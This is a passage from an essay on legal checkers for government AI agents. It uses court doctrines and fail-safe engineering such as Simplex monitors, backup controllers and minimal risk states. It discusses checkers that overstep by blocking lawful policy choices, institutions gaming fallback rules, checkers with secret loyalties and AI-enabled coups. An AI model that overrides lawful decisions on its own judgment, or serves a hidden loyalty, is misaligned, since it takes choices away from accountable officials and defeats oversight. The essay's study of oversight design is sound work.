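*Law-Following AI* describes the reaction when an AI system seemed to impose its maker's values on lawful requests. In early 2024, Google's Gemini image generator drew racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, and refused to draw a white couple although it drew couples of other races. Many critics concluded that AI companies were pushing their employees' politics. The paper adds that studies consistently find the political views these models express to be closest to the centre-left. If the checker blocked a right-wing minister's welfare cuts as "unwise", the minister would have good reason to suspect that its maker was also pushing its employees' politics.

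If a checker finds that a lawful order will make thousands of people homeless, it should report this. It can pass the order with a warning attached, so that the minister has the same information and still makes the decision.

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, notes that American agencies usually know more about their fields than the legislators who create them or the judges who review them. If legislators or judges interfere too much, he argues, the benefits of delegation disappear. A very capable checker may have more expertise than the ministry it reviews, which makes interference more tempting. It still wouldn't have the authority to choose, because the legislature gave the choice to the minister.

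### How courts review a choice

Like a legal checker, courts have to stop abuses of discretion without making policy themselves. Their tests can be turned into instructions for the checker.

The classic English case is *Associated Provincial Picture Houses v Wednesbury Corporation* (1947). A town let a cinema open on Sundays only if it admitted no children under fifteen, and the owner sued. The Court of Appeal upheld the condition, saying that a court could overturn such a decision as unreasonable only if no reasonable authority could have made it. Lord Greene gave the example of dismissing a teacher because she had red hair. English judges look more closely when fundamental rights are at stake, and in human-rights cases they ask whether the interference is proportionate to its aim.

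Under the matching instruction, the checker blocks a choice within the institution's powers only if no reasonable institution could have made it. For example, the minister could suspend every household more than sixty days late, but could not suspend only the late households whose surnames begin with M. Stricter instructions would apply to detention or surveillance.

By design, this test lets through many foolish and harsh decisions. A checker might apply it with less restraint than a judge would, because the reviewer must be able to imagine a reasonable person who disagrees, and a model with strong views may find most disagreement unreasonable. Designers could look for this problem by giving the checker old cases in which courts upheld harsh policies from governments of different parties, and counting how many of the policies it blocks.

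American federal courts pay more attention to an agency's reasons. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, they set aside agency actions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the road-safety agency had scrapped a rule requiring new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. It explained that most manufacturers planned to fit belts that drivers could easily detach. The Supreme Court accepted that the agency could choose between policies, but objected that it hadn't considered the obvious alternative of simply requiring airbags.

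Caputo explains that this approach helps reviewers who know less than the agency, because a judge who can't tell whether a decision is correct can still check whether the agency gave reasons and considered all the evidence. The reasons also have to be the agency's real ones, not justifications its lawyers invented afterwards.

The checker's instruction would be to return an order if the file lacks the institution's reason, the evidence for it or an answer to the obvious alternatives. Returning the order is better than blocking it here. American courts usually send a badly explained decision back to the agency, which may make the same decision again with better reasons. The checker should list what is missing and pass the order when the institution supplies it. In the flood case, the river gauge reading and a sentence about the town should be enough, because a flood leaves little time for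 paperwork.

A copy of the American test would lose some of its value, because a ministry's AI system can now write a sixty-page justification for almost any decision in minutes, with an answer to every alternative. When officials needed months to write one, its existence showed that somebody had thought about the decision. The checker should therefore give the most weight to evidence that existed before the order. It also lacks the help judges get from opposing lawyers, who have every reason to point out what the agency left out.

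### Who interprets an unclear statute

American courts used to give agencies a similar freedom to interpret statutes. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 decision, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have read it differently. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains that judges must now use independent judgment. They may still seek help from the interpretations of those who run the programme, according to the text of the decision in Tax Notes' *Supreme Court Overrules Chevron*.

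This change can reverse the result from a checker that forecasts court rulings. Suppose "persistently failed" appears in an American federal statute, and the ministry's reading is reasonable but has a 40 per cent chance of being the best one. Under *Chevron*, a court would probably have upheld it, so the chance of illegality might have been 10 per cent. After *Loper Bright*, it is about 60 per cent. A checker with a threshold of 50 per cent would have passed the order in May 2024 and blocked it in July under the same statute.

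The sixty-day power would be as wide as before. *After Chevron* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) stresses that courts must still give significant deference to an agency's discretionary decisions and findings of fact. *Administrative Law After Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (CAELP, 2024) says that Congress often delegates such discretion and that courts have to enforce its limits.

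The checker should work out the best reading of the statute for itself and give the institution's reading only as much weight as its reasoning deserves. If the best reading leaves the choice to the institution, the checker should review only the limits of the power and the reasons for using it.

If a statute lets the minister suspend payments where "appropriate", the checker could treat that word as an unclear term to interpret or as permission for the minister to decide. Interpreting it would give the checker control of the policy. *Loper Bright* mentions "appropriate" and "reasonable" as words that can leave an agency flexibility, so a checker should normally treat them as grants of discretion.

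Even if the checker classified every word correctly, the ministry's specialists would no longer win close arguments about statutes they have administered for decades, and a nationwide programme could change with each new forecast of what judges will think. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda by several legal scholars, asks whether any deference to the executive is justified once AI gives courts and Congress comparable expertise. Deference based on expertise may not be, but the minister's choice under the sixty-day statute never depended on her being an expert.

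### Lawful powers and unlawful purposes

An order can stay within a power's limits and still be illegal because of its purpose. In *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that ministers must use discretion granted by a statute to promote that statute's aims.

In the late 1980s, the Conservative leaders of Westminster City Council in London concentrated sales of council homes in eight marginal wards, because they expected homeowners to vote Conservative. The council had the power to sell its homes, but in *Porter v Magill* (2001) the House of Lords held that it could not use that power to win elections, and that its former leader and her deputy had to repay more than £26 million. A checker that read only the papers for a single flat would have found a willing buyer and a valid power to sell, and would have missed the electoral purpose.

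The problem is worse when the orders come from different agencies. Suppose a government wants to silence a critical newspaper before an election, and gives these orders within a month:

1. The tax authority audits the paper's accounts for the last three years.
2. The fire inspectorate closes one of its printing halls until an electrician replaces the wiring.
3. The interior ministry reviews the work permits of two foreign editors.
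4. The culture ministry moves its paid public notices to another paper.
5. The postal service ends a discretionary discount on deliveries.

Each agency has the power to give its order and a plausible reason for doing so. A checker that reads the orders one at a time correctly passes all five, given what it can see, but the newspaper still runs out of money three weeks before the vote.

A checker that received all five orders together could detect how unlikely the combination was. Suppose a company receives each type of order about once in five years, or one month in sixty. If the orders were independent, all five would reach the same company in the same month about once in 780 million company-months (60⁵). In a country with 100,000 companies, that would happen about once in 650 years.

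But the orders might share an innocent cause. A former employee who reports false accounts, dangerous wiring and irregular work permits will bring several inspectors at once. The checker should therefore ask human reviewers to investigate the pattern. Blocking the fifth order would accomplish little, because the postal discount was the smallest of the paper's problems.

Direct evidence of purpose is better than statistics. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court considered a plan to add a citizenship question to the census. The government said it needed the answers to enforce voting rights. Internal documents showed that the commerce secretary had wanted the question from the start, and that his staff had then looked for another department to request it. The Court found that the law allowed such a question, but it rejected the official reason as contrived.

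The equivalent evidence for an AI agent would be its instructions. A checker that read the whole conversation behind an order might find a minister asking the agent to look for anything it could use against the paper. Officials would soon learn to discuss such motives in person instead. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court also barred judges from considering a president's motives when deciding whether an act was official. A checker that examined those motives would sometimes go further than a court could.

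People inside government have often exposed what official records concealed. Lawfare lists the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers and the abuses at Abu Ghraib among the scandals they revealed. It argues that government AI systems won't speak up by default, because engineers will build them to protect secrets. If agents replaced the clerks at all five agencies, no clerks would be left to tell each other informally what they had seen.

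### The cost of seeing more

To detect such patterns, a checker would need a record of every agency's orders over several years. It would sometimes need personal information too. For example, checking whether tax audits fall mainly on the government's opponents requires a list of citizens by political loyalty. That list would greatly help a government that wanted to persecute its opponents, so a safeguard against political audits could make such audits easier to carry out.

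Military and intelligence orders raise a similar problem, because a complete record of them would be a valuable target for foreign spies. But Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from a 2025 book on AI in national security, argues that limiting how many people know about a policy can make the policy worse and help officials hide their mistakes. It suggests that Congress would probably have given President Johnson narrower authority to use force in Vietnam if more of its members had known the truth about the Gulf of Tonkin incident.

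One compromise is to share totals instead of files. The tax authority could send coded identities of audited taxpayers to an independent election commission, which would match them against its register of party donors and report only how many appeared on both lists. The total might reveal a campaign against 400 donors but would probably miss revenge against one. The newspaper case would need something more intrusive, such as a small office that could link different agencies' orders about the same company and open the files only when several orders arrived close together. Lawfare treats it as an open question whether AI systems could audit other government AI systems without revealing sensitive information.

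### The president's reading of the law

The institution's discretion discussed so far is about what to do within the law. American presidents also claim the authority to decide what the law means for everyone who works under them.

The Attorney General usually gives legal opinions through the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. According to the Department of Justice's *Office of Legal Counsel*, the office answers legal questions that are especially complex or important, and those on which agencies disagree. Its authority comes from the Attorney General, whose duty to give legal opinions dates from 1789.

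In *The Practice of Executive Constitutionalism*, Clarke and Epps (2025) report that nearly everyone treats the office's opinions as binding on the executive branch, though not on the president. They find surprisingly little legal basis for this. Early attorneys general mostly gave recommendations. In 1882, President Chester Arthur asked whether Interior Department officials had to follow an opinion they seemed reluctant to accept, and Attorney General Benjamin Brewster replied that it was "advisory only". The idea that opinions are binding developed slowly and became standard much later than most lawyers assume.

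If the opinions bind only by custom, Congress could probably make them advisory for AI agents, but a reading that the president personally adopts is harder to set aside. Executive Functions' *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch* gives the usual argument that the Constitution makes the president responsible for faithfully executing the laws, and nobody can execute a law without interpreting it, so his interpretation binds his subordinates. An executive order of February 2025 made the legal opinions of the President and the Attorney General controlling for all executive employees. Executive Functions accepts that the principle has a long history, but warns that it depends on lawyers who are willing to object when a president calls his wishes lawful without consulting the law.

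A dispute over White House records shows how this could produce a deadlock. On 1 April 2026, the office released an opinion that the Presidential Records Act, which requires the White House to preserve official records, was unconstitutional and that the President need not obey it. Shaub (2026), a former lawyer at the office, points out in the critique *A New Low?* that the 52-page opinion never mentions the constitutional clause giving Congress power over federal property. The Supreme Court had upheld a similar statute in 1977.

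On 20 May, Judge John Bates ruled that White House officials must keep following the Act, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026). He ordered staff not to rely on the opinion, but his order did not cover the President, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Historical Association v. Trump*. The government appealed, and the appeals court heard the case in October.

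Suppose an AI agent had managed the White House's files that spring, and an official had ordered it to delete some emails. A checker that predicted how courts would rule would have blocked the order, while an agent bound by the office's opinion would have obeyed. The judge didn't rule for seven weeks, and by then the emails might have been unrecoverable.

Congress might therefore want to require agents to refuse orders that rest on a president's mistaken reading. The argument against such a law is that it would take away part of the president's constitutional job. The Supreme Court strengthened this argument in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). By six votes to three, it struck down a law that protected members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without cause, and held that a president must be able to remove those who exercise executive power for him. If Congress can't give him a human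 subordinate he can't dismiss, it seems odd that it could give him thousands of artificial ones built to refuse some of his orders. The president might also be able to dismiss whoever runs the checker, because blocking executive orders looks like an executive power.

The records opinion would also supply an argument against the mandate. In it, the Office of Legal Counsel claims that Congress's power to pass laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out executive power doesn't cover a statute that burdens that power instead of facilitating it, and an agent that refuses orders certainly burdens it. Shaub replies that the office invented this principle, and notes that the Justice Department's brief cited only the opinion for it. The office's earlier *Issues Raised by Foreign Relations Authorization Bill* (1990) also concluded that a president may refuse to enforce a provision he believes unconstitutional,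 at least if it infringes the separation of powers. He might therefore declare the mandate void and buy more obedient agents.

Supporters of a mandate can answer that an AI agent is equipment, not an officer. Congress doesn't have to fund the agent, and it can refuse to buy a weapon without a safety catch. The Constitution also gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces, which would help justify applying the mandate to the troop order. The president could still interpret the law, argue for his reading in court and ask human officials to act on it. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good arguments that a mandate would be constitutional, but they want the case to be airtight because the present Supreme Court is so sympathetic to presidential power.

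The distinction between policy and law supports letting the checker block orders. *The Unitary Executive Without Inherent Presidential Removal Power* (Harrison 2023) argues that presidents control the policy choices that statutes give to executive officials, but that Congress has considerable freedom in structuring the executive branch. *Slaughter* rejected Harrison's view that the Constitution gives the president no power of removal, but the distinction still matters because an agent could follow every lawful policy choice the president made and refuse only what the law forbids. The reply is that the president and the agent disagree about what the law forbids, and somebody has to decide. A president can get around a mistaken refusal by asking a human official as long as plenty of them remain, but a refusal comes much closer to a veto once agents do most of the work.

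A narrow mandate would be easier to defend. It could require agents to follow court rulings over any contrary executive opinion, and otherwise to accept a reading that the president had personally signed and published. An agent under that rule would probably have kept the White House emails because of the 1977 decision. The rule would offer much less protection on questions that courts rarely hear, such as the use of force abroad, but the Supreme Court would be most likely to strike down a mandate broad enough to cover them.

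## Fail-safe and fail-operational design

The agent has to do something while a deadlock lasts, no matter who has the final say on what the law means. Under default-deny, it does not carry out the order, which keeps money going to the households in the benefits case but lets the town flood. Engineers have dealt with a related problem for more than a century, since they have to decide in advance what a machine will do if a part fails while it is running.

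### What a machine does when a part fails

A traditional railway signal needs an electric current to show green. If a wire breaks or the battery runs down, the signal turns red and trains stop. This is *fail-safe* design, in which likely faults lead to a harmless state. It doesn't cover every fault, since a stray wire touching the circuit could still turn the signal green in front of an occupied track.

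A vault door is *fail-secure*, meaning it stays locked during a power cut, so a thief gains nothing by cutting the power. The electric lock on a fire exit is *fail-safe* and releases, because people may need to get out. Saltzer and Schroeder used "fail-safe" for computers that refuse access by default, which a locksmith would call fail-secure. Default-deny, which is also fail-secure, protects the law from an institution that might break it but does nothing for people who need the order carried out.

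Aircraft flight controls can't use either method, because they can't be switched off safely in mid-air. They have to be *fail-operational*, so airliners carry several flight computers, and if one breaks down the others keep working. In *degraded operation*, a machine still does its job, but less well. For example, a car engine with a fault may enter a "limp-home" mode that lets the driver go slowly to a garage.

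Engineers use "fail-safe" and "fail-operational" loosely. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021), Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues found that some publications call a car system fail-operational if it keeps working as normal after a fault, and others if it works just long enough for the car to stop. They propose asking whether the system is still safe, whether it still does its job, and whether it does the job as well as before. A fail-safe system stops doing its job but remains safe. A system that cannot stay safe is "fail-unsafe", even if it still does its job.

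Whether a design counts as fail-safe, fail-operational or degraded depends on where the engineer draws the boundary of the system. Stolte and colleagues give the example of a steering system with two motors. If one motor develops a fault and switches itself off, that motor has failed safely. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the other motor is strong enough to do all the work, and degraded if it is weaker but can still steer the car safely.

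The same is true of a ministry. If its payment agent shuts down and 300 clerks can pay the most urgent claims by hand, the agent has failed safely and the ministry is in degraded operation. But if the ministry dismissed the clerks last year, the same shutdown leaves 40,000 households without money, so stopping the agent has become dangerous even though the agent hasn't changed.

### A harmless state within reach

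Fail-safe design works only if the machine can reach a safe state, which Stolte and colleagues define as one in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. This definition allows some risk, and a safe state can have other drawbacks, such as the delay to passengers when a train stops.

The state also has to be reachable in time. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything, but it is no longer safe, because it can't stop before the wall. A car travelling at speed *v* with maximum braking *a* needs a distance of

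$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 100 miles per hour, with good brakes, that is roughly 400 feet. The car was therefore unsafe well before it came within two feet of the wall.

Orders have a similar point of no return. If evacuating the town takes six hours, the agency in the flood case can still do it safely at seven in the morning, but not at noon, when the water is two hours away. An agent that checks only whether anyone has been hurt will detect the problem too late.

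The obvious safe state for the benefits order is to keep paying. This costs more the longer the dispute lasts, but a court has months before the expense becomes comparable to the harm of thousands of evictions.

Even here, "stop" is a misleading instruction, because the block has to stop the suspension while the payments continue. An agent that switched itself off in response to a block would cut off all 40,000 households, which is exactly what the ministry wanted. The safe state is to keep paying, so the payment system must be reliable enough to run throughout the dispute.

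The flood order has no safe state. If the gate stays shut, the water enters the town. Opening it does less harm but still floods the farms. The water has nowhere else to go, and two hours later nobody can reverse either result.

### The minimal risk condition

A self-driving car that cannot finish its trip must often choose between imperfect stopping places. It performs a manoeuvre to reach a *minimal risk condition*, usually by stopping on the hard shoulder or, if it can't get there, in its lane. The term comes from SAE J3016, an engineering standard that defines the levels of driving automation. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), the standard allows either a person or the driving system to bring the car to this condition.

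In simpler automated systems, the safe state is to hand control to a person. *Functional Safety of Automated Driving Systems* (Martin, Tschabuschnig and colleagues, 2017) goes through the levels of driving automation. When a driver-assistance system fails, the driver takes over. At the highest level the paper covers, the system has to keep control itself because there may be nobody ready to drive. Similarly, a government AI agent could hand blocked cases to experienced staff while the ministry still has them, but it would need its own fallback once they have gone.

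ISO 26262, the international safety standard for road vehicle electronics, requires a safe state after a dangerous fault. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) explains that for a self-driving car, this means most of the driving system needs redundant parts, so that no single fault can prevent the car from reaching its minimal risk condition. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) lists steering, brakes, sensors and control algorithms among the parts that need a second copy.

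If a vehicle can't reach a safe state quickly enough, ISO 26262 requires its designers to specify an "emergency operation" that keeps people safe until it can. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018) includes guidance on functions that must stay available for safety and on how long emergency operation is tolerable. Under the standard, switching off isn't the right response to every fault, so designers have to specify which functions continue, how well they must work and for how long.

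A minimal risk condition can still be dangerous. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, stress that it is only the least risky state available at the time. Stopping in a motorway lane may be a car's best option, but a lorry could still hit it. Kröger and Brettin list almost thirty reasons for such a stop, from flash ice to passengers interfering with the controls, and find that regulations cover very little of what should happen afterwards. Under EU rules, a fully automated car may leave the condition only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause has gone.

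That operator may have no good choice, because leaving the car in the lane is dangerous and so is moving a car with a faulty steering motor across two lanes of traffic. Kröger and Brettin suggest that perhaps a car shouldn't drive itself in an area where a stop would leave it in an unacceptable position, even if it normally drives well.

This advice applies to governments too. Before an agency puts an AI agent in charge of a floodgate, it should ask what happens if the checker blocks an order during a storm. If people may drown while lawyers settle the objection, the agency needs a better fallback before it deploys the agent. As with the EU rule about leaving the condition, a legal block should end when someone has dealt with the objection, not just because a few hours have passed.

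### A simpler controller in reserve

In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona fainted during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

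Hobbs and colleagues use the incident to explain *runtime assurance*, which means checking a machine's actions while it operates and replacing the dangerous ones. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture. It has a *primary controller*, which does the job well but can't be fully verified, and a *backup controller*, which does much less but behaves predictably. The primary controller may be a neural network or, in the F-16, the pilot. A *monitor* detects danger, and a switch selects which controller's command reaches the machine.

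It works as follows:

1. The primary controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts where the machine would be after that action.
3. It then calculates whether the backup could still bring the machine to safety from there.
4. If so, the proposed action goes ahead unchanged.
5. If not, the backup takes over while it still can.
6. The primary controller regains control when the machine meets a release condition.

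If $u_{\text{des}}$ is the action the primary controller wants and $u_{\text{b}}$ is the backup's action, the machine carries out

$$u_{\text{act}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{des}} & \text{if the backup could still ensure safety afterwards} \\ u_{\text{b}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The monitor needs to check only whether the backup could still bring the system to a safe state after the proposed action, not whether the action is wise. Engineers can therefore replace the primary controller with a more complicated one without verifying the backup again.

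The backup can use an older design. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The secondary controller keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend Simplex for vehicles and robots that use large AI models. They say it separates capability from authority, since a powerful model can propose actions but keeps control only while the safety conditions hold. They distinguish switching to the backup from "shielding", which rejects or trims a single dangerous action and leaves the primary controller in charge.

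A backup that intervenes too early is a nuisance. To set the timing for Auto GCAS, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. From the results, they decided that the system should wait until about a second and a half before it would be too late. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off.

### The lawful minimum action

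The legal equivalent of a backup controller would be a *lawful minimum action*, which has its own legal basis and is approved in advance. The agent takes this action when a block would otherwise leave people exposed to serious harm. It does only what is needed to prevent that harm, and the dispute over the order continues afterwards.

| Runtime assurance | Legal deadlock |
|---|---|
| Primary controller's action | The institution's order |
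| Monitor | The checker, and a clock showing when waiting becomes dangerous |
| Backup controller | The lawful minimum action |
| Safe state | A situation in which people can wait for a ruling |
| Release condition | A decision that lifts or confirms the block |

In the flood case, suppose the forecast puts the river's peak 40 centimetres above the town's flood wall, plus or minus 20 centimetres. The agency orders its agent to open the gate fully, which would lower the peak by 100 centimetres and flood 900 hectares. The checker blocks the order at 12:01 because it finds the agency's legal authority to flood private land doubtful.

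During the previous summer, however, a court heard the farmers and approved a smaller opening for emergencies. If the effects are proportional to the opening, the agent needs to open the gate by

$$\frac{40 + 20}{100} = 60\%$$

The river then rises no higher than the top of the wall, even if the forecast is 20 centimetres too low. It floods 540 hectares and leaves the other 360 dry.

The agent doesn't open the gate at 12:01, because reviewers may still settle the dispute, but it warns the farms while they review. Earlier, the reviewers had to finish by 13:15 to leave 45 minutes before 14:00 for the warnings and the machinery. If the warnings go out during the review, the agent only has to start the machinery afterwards. If that takes ten minutes and the agent keeps five in reserve, the reviewers have until 13:45.

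If they lift the block by then, the agent carries out the full order. If they haven't answered, it opens the gate by 60 per cent. If they rule against the agency, the agent refuses the full opening but can still open the gate by 60 per cent, since that has a separate legal basis. When the danger has passed, the agent closes the gate, and the agency pays the farmers under the terms the court set.

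Some details from aviation also apply to the gate. If the agent closed the gate as soon as the river dropped a centimetre below the danger level, it might have to reopen it ten minutes later. Hobbs and colleagues describe "latched" systems, which stay in backup mode until they meet a separate release condition. The gate could stay open until the river had been 30 centimetres below the wall for an hour. The fallback must also avoid creating new dangers. Auto GCAS doesn't take over during landing or aerial refuelling, and the agent shouldn't release the water while a school bus is on the road through the fields.

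The separate legal basis is essential because, if the agency has no power to flood private land, opening the gate by 60 per cent is just as illegal as opening it fully. A statute or a court order can supply the basis in advance. Otherwise, the agent might have to rely on the general doctrine of public necessity. In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), California's supreme court held that an official who had blown up a house to stop a fire from spreading through San Francisco didn't have to pay the owner. But a checker that could apply such a broad doctrine during an emergency could use it to justify almost any order, so a prior ruling is much better.

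The court might also refuse. The agency would then learn in July, rather than two hours before the flood, that it can't use the farmland in November. It would have months to raise the flood wall or plan an evacuation.

For the benefits order, the minimum action is to keep paying the households and record what each one receives, in case a court later allows the ministry to recover the money. For the troop order, it is to leave the units in their barracks and report the alleged infiltration to the defence minister, the head of government and the civilian police, who can act on the general's warning if it is true and will have evidence against him if he is lying.

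*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out that engineers have to design the switching rule for each use. Lawyers would have to do the same for each kind of order, which would take a lot of work because a ministry may give thousands of kinds. Most have an obvious safe state, so the legislature could start with those that don't, such as orders about floods, epidemics, power supplies and air traffic.

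### Weapons that people rely on

Refusal is hardest to regard as safe when the agent is an autonomous weapon. O'Keefe and colleagues report that the 2025 workshop on law-following AI discussed two kinds of mistake. A weapon with permissive targeting rules will harm civilians unnecessarily, but one that wrongly refuses to engage a lawful target could be catastrophic for the soldiers relying on it.

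Suppose an automated gun protects a checkpoint. A car 300 metres away is approaching at 60 kilometres per hour and will arrive in 18 seconds. It might contain a bomb or a family fleeing from a battle, and the checker blocks an order to fire because it can't determine which. The soldiers may die if the driver is an attacker and the gun doesn't fire, but firing at a family kills several innocent people.

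No reviewer can sensibly decide that in 18 seconds, but the designers can prepare something less drastic than firing. The system could switch on warning lights at once, then raise a steel barrier if the car doesn't slow down. If the barrier takes five seconds to rise, the system can wait up to 13 seconds before raising it. The soldiers can use that time to take cover. This won't stop every bomb, but it makes both mistakes less deadly.

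A planned attack on a building is different because nobody at the army's base depends on that strike in the next 18 seconds. If the checker blocks it, the army can usually check again and attack tomorrow. Refusing is therefore a safe state for most planned attacks, with exceptions such as an attack on a missile launcher that is about to fire at a city.

The law of war also treats the two mistakes differently. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has signed but not ratified, requires armies to treat a person as a civilian when there is doubt, so soldiers have to accept some extra danger to avoid killing civilians. Military lawyers disagree about how much, and the rule doesn't forbid soldiers from defending themselves.

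Such rules will be hard for a checker to apply, even if it can state them accurately. O'Keefe and colleagues note that an attack's legality can depend on its "military advantage", which nobody knows how to calculate in the abstract. States often consider it impossible to define fully which civilians lose their protection by taking part in the fighting. Zheng and colleagues describe the same problem in engineering, where even "maintain a safe distance" has no precise meaning until someone specifies the speed, the weather and the type of road.

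The workshop's warning is convincing for weapons that protect people from an attack already under way, especially when the defence puts few civilians at risk. The clearest example is shooting down an incoming missile over the sea. The warning is much weaker for planned strikes. It also depends partly on an earlier choice by the army, because soldiers rely on the automated gun only if their commanders have given them no other protection. An army that expects its checker to block some orders can keep a human crew at the checkpoint.

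### Where the analogy fails

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) gives the example of a system with two temperature sensors. If their readings differ by 5°C or more, the system treats this as a fault and switches to a safe state. It can do so without identifying which sensor is wrong, because the difference shows that at least one is.

A design that treats the ministry and the checker as two sensors, and waits whenever they disagree, overlooks the ministry's incentives. The ministry wants a particular answer and can learn how the system works, whereas a sensor doesn't fail more often when its owner would profit from the failure. If a ministry discovers that its agent takes the minimum action whenever a flood gauge goes offline, the gauge may start going offline more often. Past failure rates are therefore a poor guide to what an institution will do once it knows the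 rule.

The ministry may also be right, and able to explain why. An engineer can ignore a faulty sensor's reading, but a legal system that ignored the ministry's argument would be unfair and would make more mistakes. The minimum action should therefore give the reviewers more time to hear that argument, without replacing the hearing.

A legal dispute also isn't a malfunction, and ISO 26262 covers only hazards caused by malfunctioning electronic systems. In the benefits case, the agent, the checker and the ministry's lawyers may all be working perfectly and still disagree because nobody has settled what "persistently failed" means, and replacing a part won't settle it.

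This also weakens the strongest argument for Simplex, that its monitor and backup can be simple enough for engineers to verify. That simplicity is one answer to a question Hobbs and colleagues ask about monitors, "who checks the checker?" A monitor can calculate a car's stopping distance from a short formula, but there is no such formula for whether an order is legal. A legal checker is probably as complicated as the agent it reviews and may share its mistakes. The simple, verifiable parts therefore have to be the minimum action and the facts that trigger it. Engineers can test whether a gate opens by 60 per cent when two independent gauges show a dangerous level, even if they can't prove that the checker applies property law correctly.

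A checker that gives no answer, on the other hand, has failed as a component, and engineers know how to handle such failures. The checker can send a regular "heartbeat" signal so that the agent notices within seconds when the checker goes offline. A spare checker from another developer, on a separate power supply and network, can then take over. If the spare gives no answer either, the agent should wait if the order has a safe state and otherwise take the minimum action when time runs out. It should never treat a missing answer as a pass. Auto GCAS, by contrast, doesn't intervene if a subsystem it needs has failed, but there a trained pilot is usually awake and in control. Once the checker works again, it should review whatever the agent did in the meantime.

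Pilots can also switch Auto GCAS off, and this made them trust it more. A minister might ask for the same control over the legal checker, but an off switch is much safer when the person using it shares the danger. A pilot who misjudges the ground with the system off will probably die, but a minister risks much less personally by misreading a statute with the checker off.

The most serious problem is that an institution can declare everything essential when it benefits from continued operation. Suppose an interior ministry's agent reads the messages of 5,000 people, and the checker blocks an order to continue because the warrants have expired. The ministry replies that terrorists may strike if the agent stops for even an hour. That risk could be real for three of the 5,000, but if the ministry defines the minimum action, it will probably include monitoring all of them.

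A stricter rule would require the ministry to name the people in danger, the harm it expects and when waiting would become too dangerous. The agent could then keep monitoring the three suspects until a judge decides, under whatever emergency power the law provides, but stop reading the other 4,997 people's messages. If the ministry can't say who is in danger or when, the agent should stop completely. The legislature or a court should also keep the list of essential functions, and each entry should expire unless renewed.

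Institutions can make a function essential by removing the alternatives. The ministry that dismissed its 300 clerks can truthfully say that stopping its payment agent would hurt 40,000 households, but only because it dismissed them. Each year without a fallback strengthens its argument for overriding the checker. A legislature could prevent this by requiring the ministry to pay a sample of households by hand for one day each year, with the agent switched off.

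## Capture of the institution, the checker or the reviewers

*Capture* means that the people who control the institution, the checker or the reviewers want something no honest court would approve, such as keeping power after losing an election. A ministry can exploit the deadlock rule without being captured. For example, it may dismiss its clerks to make its agent indispensable but still want to pay benefits.

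The earlier calculations assumed that errors are accidental, so they don't apply to capture. A plotter can't count on approval from reviewers who wrongly approve one unlawful order in ten at random, but he can if he has bribed them. They could decide 9,999 other cases honestly and approve only his unlawful order, and an audit would still find an excellent record.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI will make coups easier. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and the leaders of all of them needed other people's help. Autonomous weapons could let one person seize power without that help. The paper also warns of AI systems with secret loyalties, which would appear to serve an institution while working for someone else. A legal checker could also have a secret loyalty.

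### South Korea in December 2024

On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, which his opponents controlled. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a court later found him guilty of rebellion for trying to seize the Assembly, arrest his opponents and rule without checks.

Some of the people Yoon relied on refused. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) gives the times. Yoon declared martial law at 22:27. From 22:46, Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused three times to let the special forces' helicopters into Seoul's airspace because nobody would tell him clearly what they were for. They arrived at 23:40, about forty minutes late, and the lawmakers voted to end martial law at 01:02. Without the delay, the soldiers would have had about two hours to stop the vote instead of eighty minutes. Kim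 made the helicopters wait because he lacked a fact, as a strict default-deny rule would require, not because he had found the flight illegal.

Military lawyers acted much as a legal checker should. When a commander ordered troops to seize the election commission's servers, his legal director, Colonel Yoon Bi-na, and all six her colleagues objected that this would violate the constitution and the Martial Law Act. The troops went anyway, but The Korea Times (2024) reports that they stalled, for example by eating instant noodles at a nearby shop. Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young advised the Army's 1st Corps that its orders were illegal, and the corps sent no troops.

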